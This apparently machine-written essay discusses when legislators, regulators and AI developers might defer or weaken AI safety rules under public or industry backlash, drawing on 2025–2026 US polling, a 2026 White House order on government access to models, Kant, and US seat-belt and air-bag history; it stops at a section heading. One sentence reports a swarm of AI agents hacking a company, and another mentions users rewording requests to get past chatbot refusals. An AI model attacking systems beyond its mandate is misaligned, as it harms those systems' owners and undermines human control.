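# When to delay or soften AI safety requirements under public or market backlash

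## When a safety requirement meets public or market rejection

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule meant to prevent harm, either imposed by law or adopted by a developer for its own model or conduct. For example, a law may require a company to let outsiders test a model before release, or a company may decide that its chatbot will refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Both kinds burden some people, who sometimes push back hard enough to put the requirement at risk.

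The authority in charge faces an awkward choice when it believes a requirement would prevent harm but expects that enforcing it now would lead legislators to repeal it, users to get around it, or customers to leave for a competitor without such a requirement. If that forecast is right, enforcing now would leave people with less protection than starting later, but if it is wrong, waiting would leave them exposed for longer and perhaps teach opponents that complaining works. The authority can enforce the requirement as planned, keep it but postpone its start (deferral), or reduce what it demands (softening).

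### Who can delay, and what each controls

Legislatures hold most of the power over legal duties. They write the duty, usually set the date it takes effect, and can repeal both. They can also underfund a regulator, which slows enforcement without a vote on the rule. Changing a date in a statute normally takes another statute, so a legislature that only wants more time has to reopen the text, which gives opponents another chance to change the rest of it.

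Regulators must work within the law as the legislature wrote it. Where a statute leaves details to them, they write the technical standards and can do so slowly. They also choose which firms to investigate and when to seek fines. Most cannot change a date the legislature has set, but announcing that they will bring no cases for a year has nearly the same effect.

Courts act only when someone sues. A judge can suspend a requirement while the case runs, strike it down, or order a regulator to explain why it has not acted. Judges are not supposed to consider how unpopular a rule is. A firm that expects to lose may still sue to gain time.

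Companies that build AI models decide what their models refuse, who gets access and when, and what to promise publicly about their own conduct. They can loosen a restriction in an afternoon without a vote or hearing, and outsiders may not notice. They also have some control over their legal duties, because they can comply early, challenge them in court, or keep a product out of places whose rules they dislike.

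In the United States, the federal government and the states share these powers, and the federal government has made little use of its own. By early October 2026, Congress had not agreed on a law limiting AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. President Trump had instead announced voluntary safety principles with six companies, with no stated consequence for ignoring them.

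### Public backlash and market backlash

Public backlash comes from voters or users who protest, evade the requirement, take their business elsewhere or pressure legislators. Market backlash comes from firms or investors who lobby, sue or threaten to leave, or from competitors who carry on without the safeguard.

Voters and users are often the same people, but they can judge a requirement differently in each role. Someone can want strict limits on chatbots and still be angry when her own chatbot refuses to answer a question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll which found that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, while 50% think it is good for them personally.

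Users can quickly defeat a developer's restriction by cancelling their subscriptions, lying about their age, rewording a request until the model answers, or switching to a rival's model. A minority can do this. If the users the developer most wanted to stop are only one in fifty, but are also the most likely to switch, the restriction fails even though nearly everyone obeys it. Members of the public who do not use the product have slower means, but through a legislature they can remove a legal duty altogether or impose one that no developer wanted.

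Firms try to influence the people who write the rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports spending on the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light federal regulation and whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. About $8 million of that went toward defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress.

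Leading the Future's money did not reliably defeat legislators who regulate AI. The group won 41 of 48 races, but many were in safe seats. Public First, a group on the other side with backing from the developer Anthropic, spent more than $63 million overall, including $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, among them the architects of Colorado's and California's AI laws. Leading the Future's spending did show every other legislator that writing such a law can bring a well-funded opponent, and that threat can deter legislators even if the group doesn't win many races. The split also means that the industry is not one bloc, and a developer may reject one requirement while paying to promote another.

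Competitors can undermine a safety requirement simply by not adopting it. If one developer adopts a restriction and its rivals do not, some customers switch to the rivals, and users who make dangerous requests can switch too. The first developer then loses business, and its safeguard protects fewer people than it expected.

### Is there a hostile public?

American polls from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that the public rejects safety rules for AI companies. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the campaign group Demand Progress, 76% said AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and 12% said they should not.

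That question includes no trade-off, and people readily support safety when it doesn't require giving anything up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did include one, and found that 86% supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The pollsters surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). This was two months after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so alarm may have raised support. But support was already high in an earlier Gallup survey. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even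 if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed.

The most useful of these surveys compared safety requirements with more than one alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One option required companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. It beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, but that comparison favored regulation because the alternative put all responsibility on users, which few people would accept. In a fairer test, required review beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for federal oversight varied by almost twenty points across eight ways of asking about it, from 59% to 78%, but was always a majority.

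This evidence suggests that the public wants stricter rules than much of the industry has accepted. The September 2026 agreement between the White House and the six companies is voluntary, the option that lost by 43 points in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Only 16% of voters in the same survey would bar states from regulating AI, although proposals to do so keep returning in Washington. People also don't trust companies to write the rules themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public.

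Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which about eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. This is evidence against the common argument that Americans would drop safety rules once they saw a conflict with beating China. In a Quinnipiac poll, 69% of respondents agreed that staying ahead matters, but Claims Journal notes that the poll left unclear how they ranked the two goals.

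Still, these majorities are weaker evidence of support for any particular requirement than they look. The questions cover burdens on companies, but not whether respondents would accept a chatbot that refuses their requests, demands proof of age or gives them weaker answers. Vigers and Lall say that Gallup did not explore which specific rules people want to keep. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found majorities for more regulation even among AI's heaviest users, which is some evidence against a user revolt. But people who support more regulation in the abstract may still object when a chatbot blocks their request.

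Another weakness of public support is that voters give AI low priority. Navigator Research found 66% support for more regulation, up six points since December 2025, but its respondents ranked AI behind inflation and the economy. A firm facing a costly duty has strong reason to make it its main political concern. A legislator may therefore hear from lobbyists but not from constituents about a rule that two-thirds of her voters favour.

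People who want rules may also doubt the authority that would apply them. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found in January that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A clumsy rule could turn that doubt into opposition. All of these samples are American, so they don't show what voters think in the European Union, whose AI law is among the most far-reaching.

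The public backlash in the United States in 2026 was against AI itself, especially the data centres that house the computers. Claims Journal reports that 72% would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. This opposition is not an argument for relaxing safety requirements, and it may be an argument against doing so. When the AI Policy Institute's pollsters offered a choice between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safeguards, 38% did. Those safeguards included worker protection and transparency as well as safety, so the drop does not measure demand for safety rules alone. But it suggests that some people reject AI because they see no rules on it, in which case delaying safety requirements could cause a backlash of its own. Ballot results also need careful interpretation.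 Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures restricting data centres were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules.

If an authority proposes to delay a duty on AI companies because "the public will not stand for it," most polling contradicts that claim. Market backlash is the more likely danger for such a duty. The claim of public opposition is more believable for restrictions that users feel directly, because a minority of angry customers can do damage that a survey of all adults would not predict.

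### Three ways in which backlash can matter

Backlash can matter because it would make the rule fail. An authority that relies on this forecast should be able to say how the failure would happen, such as which legislators would vote for repeal, how many users would evade the rule, or which firm would leave and what protection would be lost as a result. The forecast depends on how many people object and how much power they have, regardless of whether their complaint has merit. A majority of legislators can repeal a good rule because of a foolish objection. The forecast is also easy to abuse. A firm that threatens to leave gains if the regulator believes it, even if the firm would actually stay, and a regulator who dreads the fight has a motive to believe the threat.

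People may also have a right to be heard about rules that govern them, even when their anger would not overturn the rule. A legislature with enough votes to ignore every objection would still owe the objectors an answer. Developers are in a different position because nobody elected them. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that companies have too much power to decide alone which risks the public will bear. That argument supports giving the public a voice, and the public may use it to ask for more safety. In Verasight's survey, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, 16% would leave it to the companies, and the rest were unsure. People protected by a rule have the same claim to a hearing as those it restricts, although they are usually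 quieter because people seldom know when a safeguard has spared them from harm. A company can ask for a hearing too, but its threat to move elsewhere is bargaining power and gives it no extra right.

Complaints can also reveal that a rule is badly designed. Suppose a chatbot that refuses questions about culturing viruses also refuses a nursing student's question about how influenza spreads. That refusal is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard wrongly blocks. One well-documented example can be enough to prove the fault, which would be worth fixing even if nobody had cancelled a subscription. The natural remedy is to repair the rule. Delaying it makes sense only if the repair takes time and the faulty version does more harm in the meantime than having no safeguard.

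A user can complain in a single message that a safeguard blocked their homework, that nobody consulted them, and that they are moving to a competitor. The developer should fix the fault and respond to the complaint about consultation. Whether to weaken the safeguard to keep customers is a separate decision, which depends on how many others would leave and what answers they would get from the competitor's model. Authorities that don't separate these issues tend to treat a large number of complaints as proof of a defect, or to offer a delay when people had asked for a correction.

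This section uses six cases to test how far each reason can justify waiting. American regulators tried to require seat-belt interlocks and air bags between 1972 and 1990, long enough ago that the long-run outcome is known. Legislators postponed the start of legal duties under the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act. The other three cases concern developers: Anthropic's commitment to pause development, OpenAI's limits on emotional and sexual conversations, and the hidden safeguards in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Judging each case requires establishing who rejected the requirement, whether the evidence at the time showed that the feared failure was likely, what protected people during any delay, and whether the requirement came back. The same tests apply to companies and governments, though a legislature may need years to reverse a decision that a company could reverse in a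 day.

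## How delay differs from softening and from abandonment

Suppose a legislature passes a law whose only requirement is that, from January 1, 2027, any developer of a highly capable AI model give independent testers sixty days with it before release. The fine is $10 million for each model released untested. In the autumn of 2026 the developers protest, and the authorities have six options for calming them.

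| Response | What the authority does | Position of a developer that releases an untested model in March 2027 | What it takes for the sixty-day duty to bind with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Moves the start to January 2028 and changes nothing else | Has broken no law | The date arrives |
| Softening | Cuts the testing period to thirty days | Has broken the weaker law and owes a fine | New legislation |
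| Suspended penalties | Keeps the start date but withholds fines for a year | Has broken the law and owes nothing | The year runs out |
| Unannounced non-enforcement | Keeps everything on paper and quietly brings no cases | Has broken the law and will probably hear nothing | The regulator changes its mind |
| Replacement | Swaps the duty for another, such as publishing a summary of the developer's own tests | Has broken no law if it published the summary | New legislation |
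| Repeal | Deletes the duty | Has broken no law | New legislation |

Neither deferring a duty nor suspending its penalties leads to a fine in March 2027, but a developer that ignores the duty while fines are suspended still breaks the law. Its insurer may object, a business customer's contract may require legal compliance, and in some legal systems someone the model harms can cite the breach in court. Some firms will start testing for those reasons alone, but under a deferral the reasons don't apply until the new date.

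Deferral has another drawback when a duty applies only at a single moment, such as release. Even a good-faith one-year deferral permanently exempts the models released that year from testing, unless legislators extend the duty to models already in use. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and no later rule can recall it.

Unannounced non-enforcement leaves the text of the requirement unchanged, so the regulator can start bringing cases at any time without asking the legislature. Meanwhile, careful firms pay for testing that careless rivals skip, and the public believes it has a protection that it lacks. Announcing the pause would turn it into a suspension of penalties and would at least tell everyone when enforcement will begin.

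The line between softening and replacement is blurry. Giving outside testers thirty days weakens the original protection, but substituting a summary written by the developer changes the kind of protection, because no outsider examines the model. Colorado's legislature chose replacement in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The privacy group EPIC says the new law drops many of the original's safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

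Authorities can also combine these responses. A bill that moves the start to 2028 and cuts the period to thirty days is both a deferral and a softening, and legislators who call it a "delay" are hiding the cut. Repeal at least makes it clear that the rule has ended. The difficult cases are deferrals that legislators keep renewing and enforcement that never begins, because the rule remains law and its supporters have no single vote to oppose.

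### Kant's permission to delay

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant listed six prohibitions that states would have to accept on the way to lasting peace, and then considered which of them could be delayed.

Kant requires states to carry out three of the prohibitions promptly. They may not sign a peace treaty while secretly reserving grounds for the next war, interfere by force in another state's constitution or government, or use assassins, poisoners or other methods that would make later trust impossible. The other three forbid keeping standing armies, borrowing to finance conflicts with other states, and acquiring another state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. Kant still regards these as real prohibitions, but he lets states delay carrying them out "without, however, losing sight of the end."

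Kant permits delay because haste might damage the goal that the prohibition serves. In his view, a state that has wrongly acquired another must restore the other's freedom. It may choose a suitable moment to do so, but it may not put this off forever ("ad calendas Graecas").

Kant's example permits only a limited delay. He forbids new acquisitions of states immediately and allows only the return of those already acquired to wait. The equivalent for AI testing would be to ban new untested releases immediately but give developers time to test models already in use. An ordinary deferral instead lets developers keep releasing untested models. Kant's article on standing armies is a closer parallel to this, since states can keep their armies during the delay, but he develops his reasoning only for acquired states.

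A later passage in the same essay comes closer to the modern argument about backlash, because it applies the case against self-defeating enforcement to constitutions. *Kant on Permissive Law* (Brecher, 2025) explains that Kant allows an unjust constitution to stand for a time if premature reform could lead to anarchy, because a legal order that is only slightly just is better than none. Those in power must keep working towards reform in the meantime.

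Philosophers disagree about whether someone who uses this permission still does wrong. Reinhard Brandt's reading, long dominant among scholars, is that the act remains wrong in itself but the law provisionally tolerates it, because lawful institutions could not otherwise come into being. Brecher cites Oliver Eberl and Peter Niesen for the similar view that the permission temporarily suspends a requirement so that new norms can take hold.

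Brecher rejects this, arguing that one law cannot both prohibit an act and permit people to violate the prohibition, so the conditions for waiting must be part of the prohibition itself. A state that waits because acting now would defeat the purpose does nothing wrong, but it breaks the prohibition if it keeps waiting once that is no longer true. Kant's statement that these permissions are not exceptions to the rule of law supports Brecher. Brandt's side can cite Kant's admission that the permission lets a situation "afflicted with injustice" continue. Brecher replies that Kant allows a remedy only to be deferred, and only for as long as the remedy requires.

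The dispute affects what an authority owes to people who are harmed during a delay. Suppose criminals use an untested model to break into a hospital's computers in 2027. If Brandt is right, the delay wronged the patients, and the authority that tolerated it plausibly owes them an acknowledgement or even compensation. If Brecher is right and the conditions for waiting were met, the delay did not wrong them, though the authority should be able to show that the conditions were met. Brecher's version is more useful for judging public bodies because it permits delay only under conditions that outsiders can check. Those bodies also have more to gain from his version, which is a reason to check the conditions carefully.

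Kant does not say who should decide when haste would do damage. In his example, the state that profits from holding a territory also chooses when to give it back. A developer deciding when to apply a costly restriction to its own model has the same conflict of interest. Kant also complains, as Brecher notes, that legislators list exceptions by "groping among cases that come up" when they should put the conditions into the rule. For a delayed safety requirement, that would mean stating in the law what ends the delay.

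### Telling deferral from abandonment

Kant's reason and his limit suggest four tests:

- **Content.** The duty that applies after the delay is the same one that would have applied without it. If it is shorter or covers fewer models, the authority has softened it.
- **Automatic end.** A date or a trigger ends the delay without a new decision. A trigger is an event, such as the twentieth testing laboratory qualifying. One way to check is to imagine that everyone in government does nothing, and to see whether the duty starts anyway.
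- **A reason that can expire.** "We have too few testers" can stop being true. "Testing would slow our companies down" will be as true in 2030 as it is today, so it is really an objection to the rule.
- **Continuing work.** Somebody is hiring staff, writing test procedures and spending money so that enforcement can begin.

The content and work tests come from Kant's demand that a state keep sight of the goal. The requirement that a delay end automatically comes from his ban on postponing to a date that never comes. The reason for the delay has to be able to expire because Kant permits delay only to avoid the damage of acting too early, and at some point it should no longer be too early.

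An authority can meet any one of these tests and still be abandoning the rule. Legislators can move a fixed date again whenever they have the votes. They can choose a trigger that opponents control, such as an agreement among all the major AI powers. A regulator can hold workshops for a decade without enforcing the rule.

Failing one test also does not prove bad faith. A regulator may be serious about a rule but name no date because its engineers are still working out how to test for a new danger. A rigid date could force it into the hasty enforcement that the delay was meant to avoid. Drafters can reduce that problem by pairing a trigger with a final date. But if a delay has no automatic end, rests on a permanent objection and leaves nobody preparing for enforcement, the authority has effectively abandoned the rule.

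Suppose two neighbouring countries both have the sixty-day testing law, and their regulators issue identical announcements on the same day. Each postpones the duty to July 1, 2028, because the country has three qualified laboratories and needs about twenty. The testing requirement itself is unchanged, the new date is fixed, and the laboratory shortage can end. An outsider who reads only the announcements cannot tell the two delays apart.

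The regulator in the first country publishes a draft test procedure within four months, pays for training, and runs trials with developers who volunteer. By spring 2028 it has eighteen laboratories. The regulator in the second country leaves its testing posts vacant and still has three laboratories.

On July 1 the duty takes effect in both countries. In the first, some developers wait a few weeks for a laboratory. In the second, most cannot comply, so they must hold back their models or break the law, and legislators will almost certainly postpone the duty again. They can give the same reason as before, and it will still be true, because the shortage of laboratories ends only if someone trains testers. The second regulator may not have intended this, and perhaps the legislature refused it the money. But people in that country are just as unprotected whatever the regulator intended, and they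 could have foreseen this a year earlier from the vacant posts.

### The US order on early access to new models

In the spring of 2026 the White House began planning government checks on new AI models. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made the checks mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, officials had made them voluntary.

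Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full. Federal agencies would have had sixty days to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would have used a classified benchmark to decide which models counted. A clause ruled out mandatory licensing, so the order set deadlines for agencies but put no duty on developers. The biggest softening, from mandatory to voluntary, happened before the order was postponed.

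President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI oversight on the afternoon of May 21, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, had phoned the president and reportedly relayed industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the objectors, citing anonymous insiders who spoke to The Washington Post.

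The backlash came from only part of the market. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative supporters of the president had written to urge him to sign. The objectors feared that the order would grow into something stronger. They did not claim that it would collapse or drive companies out of the country. Their fear is a reason to oppose a rule at any time, and it has little to do with starting too early.

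They had better arguments about the length of the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that developers who take part would release their models later than those who don't. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so the government's small testing centre might not have kept up with 90-day reviews. These are good reasons to shorten the review or increase the testing budget, but they don't explain an indefinite postponement.

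The postponement also had no end date. Engadget reported that Trump had not said whether the order would change or when he would sign it. He told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, a reason that would apply for as long as there was a lead to protect. Because he had not signed the order, none of its requirements took effect, including the one for agencies to design a framework. Some officials expected to revisit the order, but outsiders could not check whether anyone was working on it. On the evidence available that evening, the postponement looked like abandonment.

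Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed the order. According to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026), a meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials the day before had helped push it through. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found the text nearly identical to the May draft, except that the window for government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Gold's industry sources said many companies had wanted a shorter period. The "postponement" was thus a brief delay followed by a softening.

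Using the four tests to predict the order's fate would have given the wrong answer. The tests show whether anything obliges an authority to return to a rule, and on May 21 nothing obliged Trump to return to this one. He did so because people around him raised it again. If they had lost the argument or been busy with something else that month, no deadline would have forced a decision.

As signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* kept the sixty-day deadline for designing the framework, and officials said in early August that they had met it. But they would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would begin using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, so outsiders could not apply the content test to it. *The Many Open Questions*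 (Conner, 2026) noted that day that they did not know which models it covered.

By then the government had already gone well beyond voluntary review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes the sequence. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system.

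The evidence that events proved Sacks right is mixed, because the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power that the June order did not create. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an order the government would gain access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. Much the same happened with the order in force, perhaps because officials never published a procedure that could have replaced the back channels. As with unannounced non-enforcement, the public could not find out what the rule was, but here companies faced more than the text required rather than less.

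There were few public signs that work continued in the autumn. In November the Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This evidence is only partial, because the order gave the National Security Agency the leading role in deciding which models to cover, and the agency's benchmark is classified.

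The administration put its public effort into its September accord with the six companies, an arrangement the president described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Deadlines were added to the accord on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

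The mandatory review in the earliest draft had not been reinstated by December. The signed order rules out using the framework to create one, so bringing it back would probably take an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear what the party would do about AI.

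## Seat-belt interlocks and air bags in the United States, 1972–1990

The White House order on early access is too recent for anyone to know the effects of its delay, but American car-safety rules show the long-run results of both pressing ahead with a requirement and postponing one. In 1973 regulators began enforcing an unpopular requirement for a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and Congress banned the mandate fourteen months later. Regulators postponed another requirement, for air bags or other automatic protection, for more than a decade, and it eventually became established.

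*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed history. Albaum discloses that he was an officer of a car insurer that supported air-bag requirements and sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body and a leading advocate of air bags. His judgments of the carmakers therefore deserve more caution than the dates and votes he reports.

### The interlock on 1974 cars

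In 1967 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit seat belts, but few people wore them. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed more than 4,000 drivers of 1968 to 1971 models and found that 16% wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities. The department's car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted protection that worked without occupants having to do anything. The options were air bags, which inflate in a crash, and automatic belts, which hang from the door and wrap around the occupant as the door closes.

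NHTSA's 1972 rule set requirements for new cars in three stages, as the appeals judge J. Skelly Wright summarised it in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979). Until August 1973, cars needed belts with a warning for people who left them unfastened. For the next two years they needed the interlock, and from August 1975 they would have to protect people automatically.

The interlock was an interim protection with a political origin. Albaum traces it to a 1971 meeting between President Nixon and Henry Ford II, after which the White House curbed the air-bag rule and the interlock became the alternative.

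The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes how the interlock worked. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then either latched the belt or pulled it more than four inches from its resting position. The order mattered because drivers had gotten around the earlier buzzers by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat or tying a knot in it. If someone unbuckled during the trip, an alarm sounded.

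Carmakers had about eighteen months' notice, and NHTSA was still changing the details in June 1973, eight weeks before the interlock requirement took effect. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked the agency to drop it, warning that unreliable interlocks would anger customers. NHTSA replied that this was speculation and that quality was the manufacturers' responsibility.

NHTSA had done very little testing of its own. The Transportation Research Board found only one trial that the agency had funded beforehand, in which researchers fitted rental cars with different systems. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no system, on 51% and 49% in cars with two kinds of reminder, and on 56% in cars with an interlock. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the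 system if it were in their own car, and those with the more demanding systems liked them less.

That third should have worried NHTSA, because people are less likely to tamper with a rented car than with their own. An earlier IIHS study of privately owned cars had also found no clear benefit from a reminder. In a sample of 5,600 cars from the 1972 model year, 18% of drivers with a buzzer and light wore belts, compared with 16% of drivers without them, a difference that could easily be chance. So before August 1973 NHTSA had good evidence that rental trials overstated compliance and that many owners would try to defeat the device. It did not know how many would succeed, or that Congress would take their side.

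### Belt use rose, then fell

At first the interlock worked much better than the rental trial had suggested. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities saw belts on 59% of drivers of 1974 cars, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. The gap was wider for lap and shoulder belts worn together, at 48% against 7%. A NHTSA study of 19 cities found 67% against about 28%. Neither study assigned cars at random, so buyers of the newer model may have differed a little from buyers of the older one, but that could hardly explain a doubling in one model year.

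The gains shrank as owners disconnected the interlock. Wright cites NHTSA figures in which belt use in cars with the interlock peaked above 60% in 1974 and quickly fell to 40%. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet later reported a survey that found belt use of 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models. People in newer cars had usually worn belts more, so the interlock seems to have had some effect even after the law stopped requiring it.

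Complaints began at once. By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters and estimated that over 98% of them opposed the interlock. Newspapers ran stories about stranded motorists, and dealers said they were losing sales. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote that the law stopped her dealer from disabling the interlock on her new car, so her teenage sons did it after two weeks. She also objected to the buzzer, but called the dashboard light "harmless and probably helpful."

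People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample. When IIHS surveyed drivers of 1974 cars, at least 29% named the interlock among the features they liked least, far below 98%. The complaints also combined objections to false positives, where a faulty interlock could strand a driver who had buckled up, with objections to any compulsion. Better engineering could have fixed only the false positives.

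### Congress bans the mandate

On August 12, 1974, the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, to forbid the interlock requirement and any belt warning other than a light. The amendment would also have let carmakers offer ordinary belts in place of automatic protection. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that angry mail had impressed members, and that few seemed to realise they were also damaging the air bag's prospects. John Moss, the amendment's strongest opponent, made little effort to save the interlock and concentrated on the air-bag rule.

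The final law, which President Ford signed on October 28, gave the department 120 days to drop the interlock and the continuous buzzer. It still allowed a rule on automatic protection, but the department would have to hold public hearings and then submit the rule to Congress, which had 60 days to reject it. Later that year Congress ended the grants it had offered to states that required people to wear seat belts.

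NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. Researchers tested an eight-second version on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, and 13.1% of drivers left wearing lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers whose cars had no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for the short reminder, which was still the federal standard thirty years later.

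The same researchers found that a better system would add a light that stayed on until the driver buckled, along with a sensor that required the driver to sit down first. Congress had banned long buzzers but apparently not long-lasting lights, and even Schlafly accepted a light, so NHTSA probably retreated further than the law required. It replaced a rule that many drivers would not tolerate with one that made no measurable difference, although a plausible intermediate rule was available.

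### Coleman's forecast about air bags

Officials kept changing the date on which cars would have to protect people automatically.

| Decision | Start of automatic protection |
|---|---|
| NHTSA rule, 1972 | August 1975 |
| NHTSA proposal, March 1974 | 1977 model year |
| Coleman, December 1976 | No date |
| Adams, June 1977 | Large cars from September 1981, all cars by September 1983 |
| Lewis, April 1981 | Large cars one year later |
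| Peck, October 1981 | Requirement rescinded |
| Dole, 1984 | Phased in from the 1987 model year, all cars by the 1990 model year |

A federal court caused part of the first delay. In December 1972 it upheld NHTSA's power to require automatic protection but found that the agency's crash-test dummies varied too much to give objective results. NHTSA fixed the dummies within a year, then cited the fight over interlocks as a reason to wait longer.

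William Coleman, President Ford's transportation secretary, made his decision on December 6, 1976, a month after Ford had lost the election. He accepted that air bags worked, that carmakers could produce them at reasonable cost, and that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But he believed that most Americans would reject the bags and that Congress would then overturn the rule. His department estimated that this would cost the industry $600 million and damage public trust in safety regulation.

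Instead of a mandate, he proposed that carmakers sell 500,000 cars with automatic protection. He wanted to win people over by showing them that the bags worked, more than to gather more data. By January he had agreements with four carmakers, including promises of capacity for 300,000 cars from General Motors and 140,000 from Ford.

This is an unusually clear use of the argument from self-defeating enforcement, because Coleman believed in the rule he was declining to impose. His evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He relied heavily on the example of the interlock, which, unlike an air bag, required drivers to do something. He could also cite poor sales at General Motors, which had once planned to sell 100,000 cars with air bags a year but had sold only about 10,000. But the company offered them on large cars during an oil crisis, and a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried to buy one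 found that the company and its dealers discouraged customers. The company's president later admitted that it "didn't really push" them. Still, a study that NHTSA commissioned found no lack of commitment at General Motors and blamed its dealers and consumers' own doubts, so the low sales probably reflected some real reluctance among buyers.

The survey results were mixed. In a General Motors survey of 475 people who had bought full-size Oldsmobiles, 57% thought air bags would be beneficial if every car had them. Only 1% had a great deal of interest in buying one at $300, and about a third did at $100. Coleman said he was relying on "every sampling of public opinion" he had seen, although IIHS had told his hearing that about 80% of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them. People's reluctance to pay for an option is also weak evidence of whether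 they would ask Congress to repeal a rule.

Like Coleman, James Gregory, the outgoing head of NHTSA, expected resistance. He predicted a "substantial adverse public and Congressional reaction" but still recommended the mandate because he thought the safety benefits would eventually outweigh the backlash. Albaum concludes that both men somewhat overestimated the resistance.

Coleman's programme was also weak because the carmakers had insisted on a clause that let them leave as soon as the department proposed a new rule. The department therefore could not run a large trial and prepare a mandate at the same time. The programme set no date or trigger for bringing the requirement back.

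### Adams's rule and the court's view of public reaction

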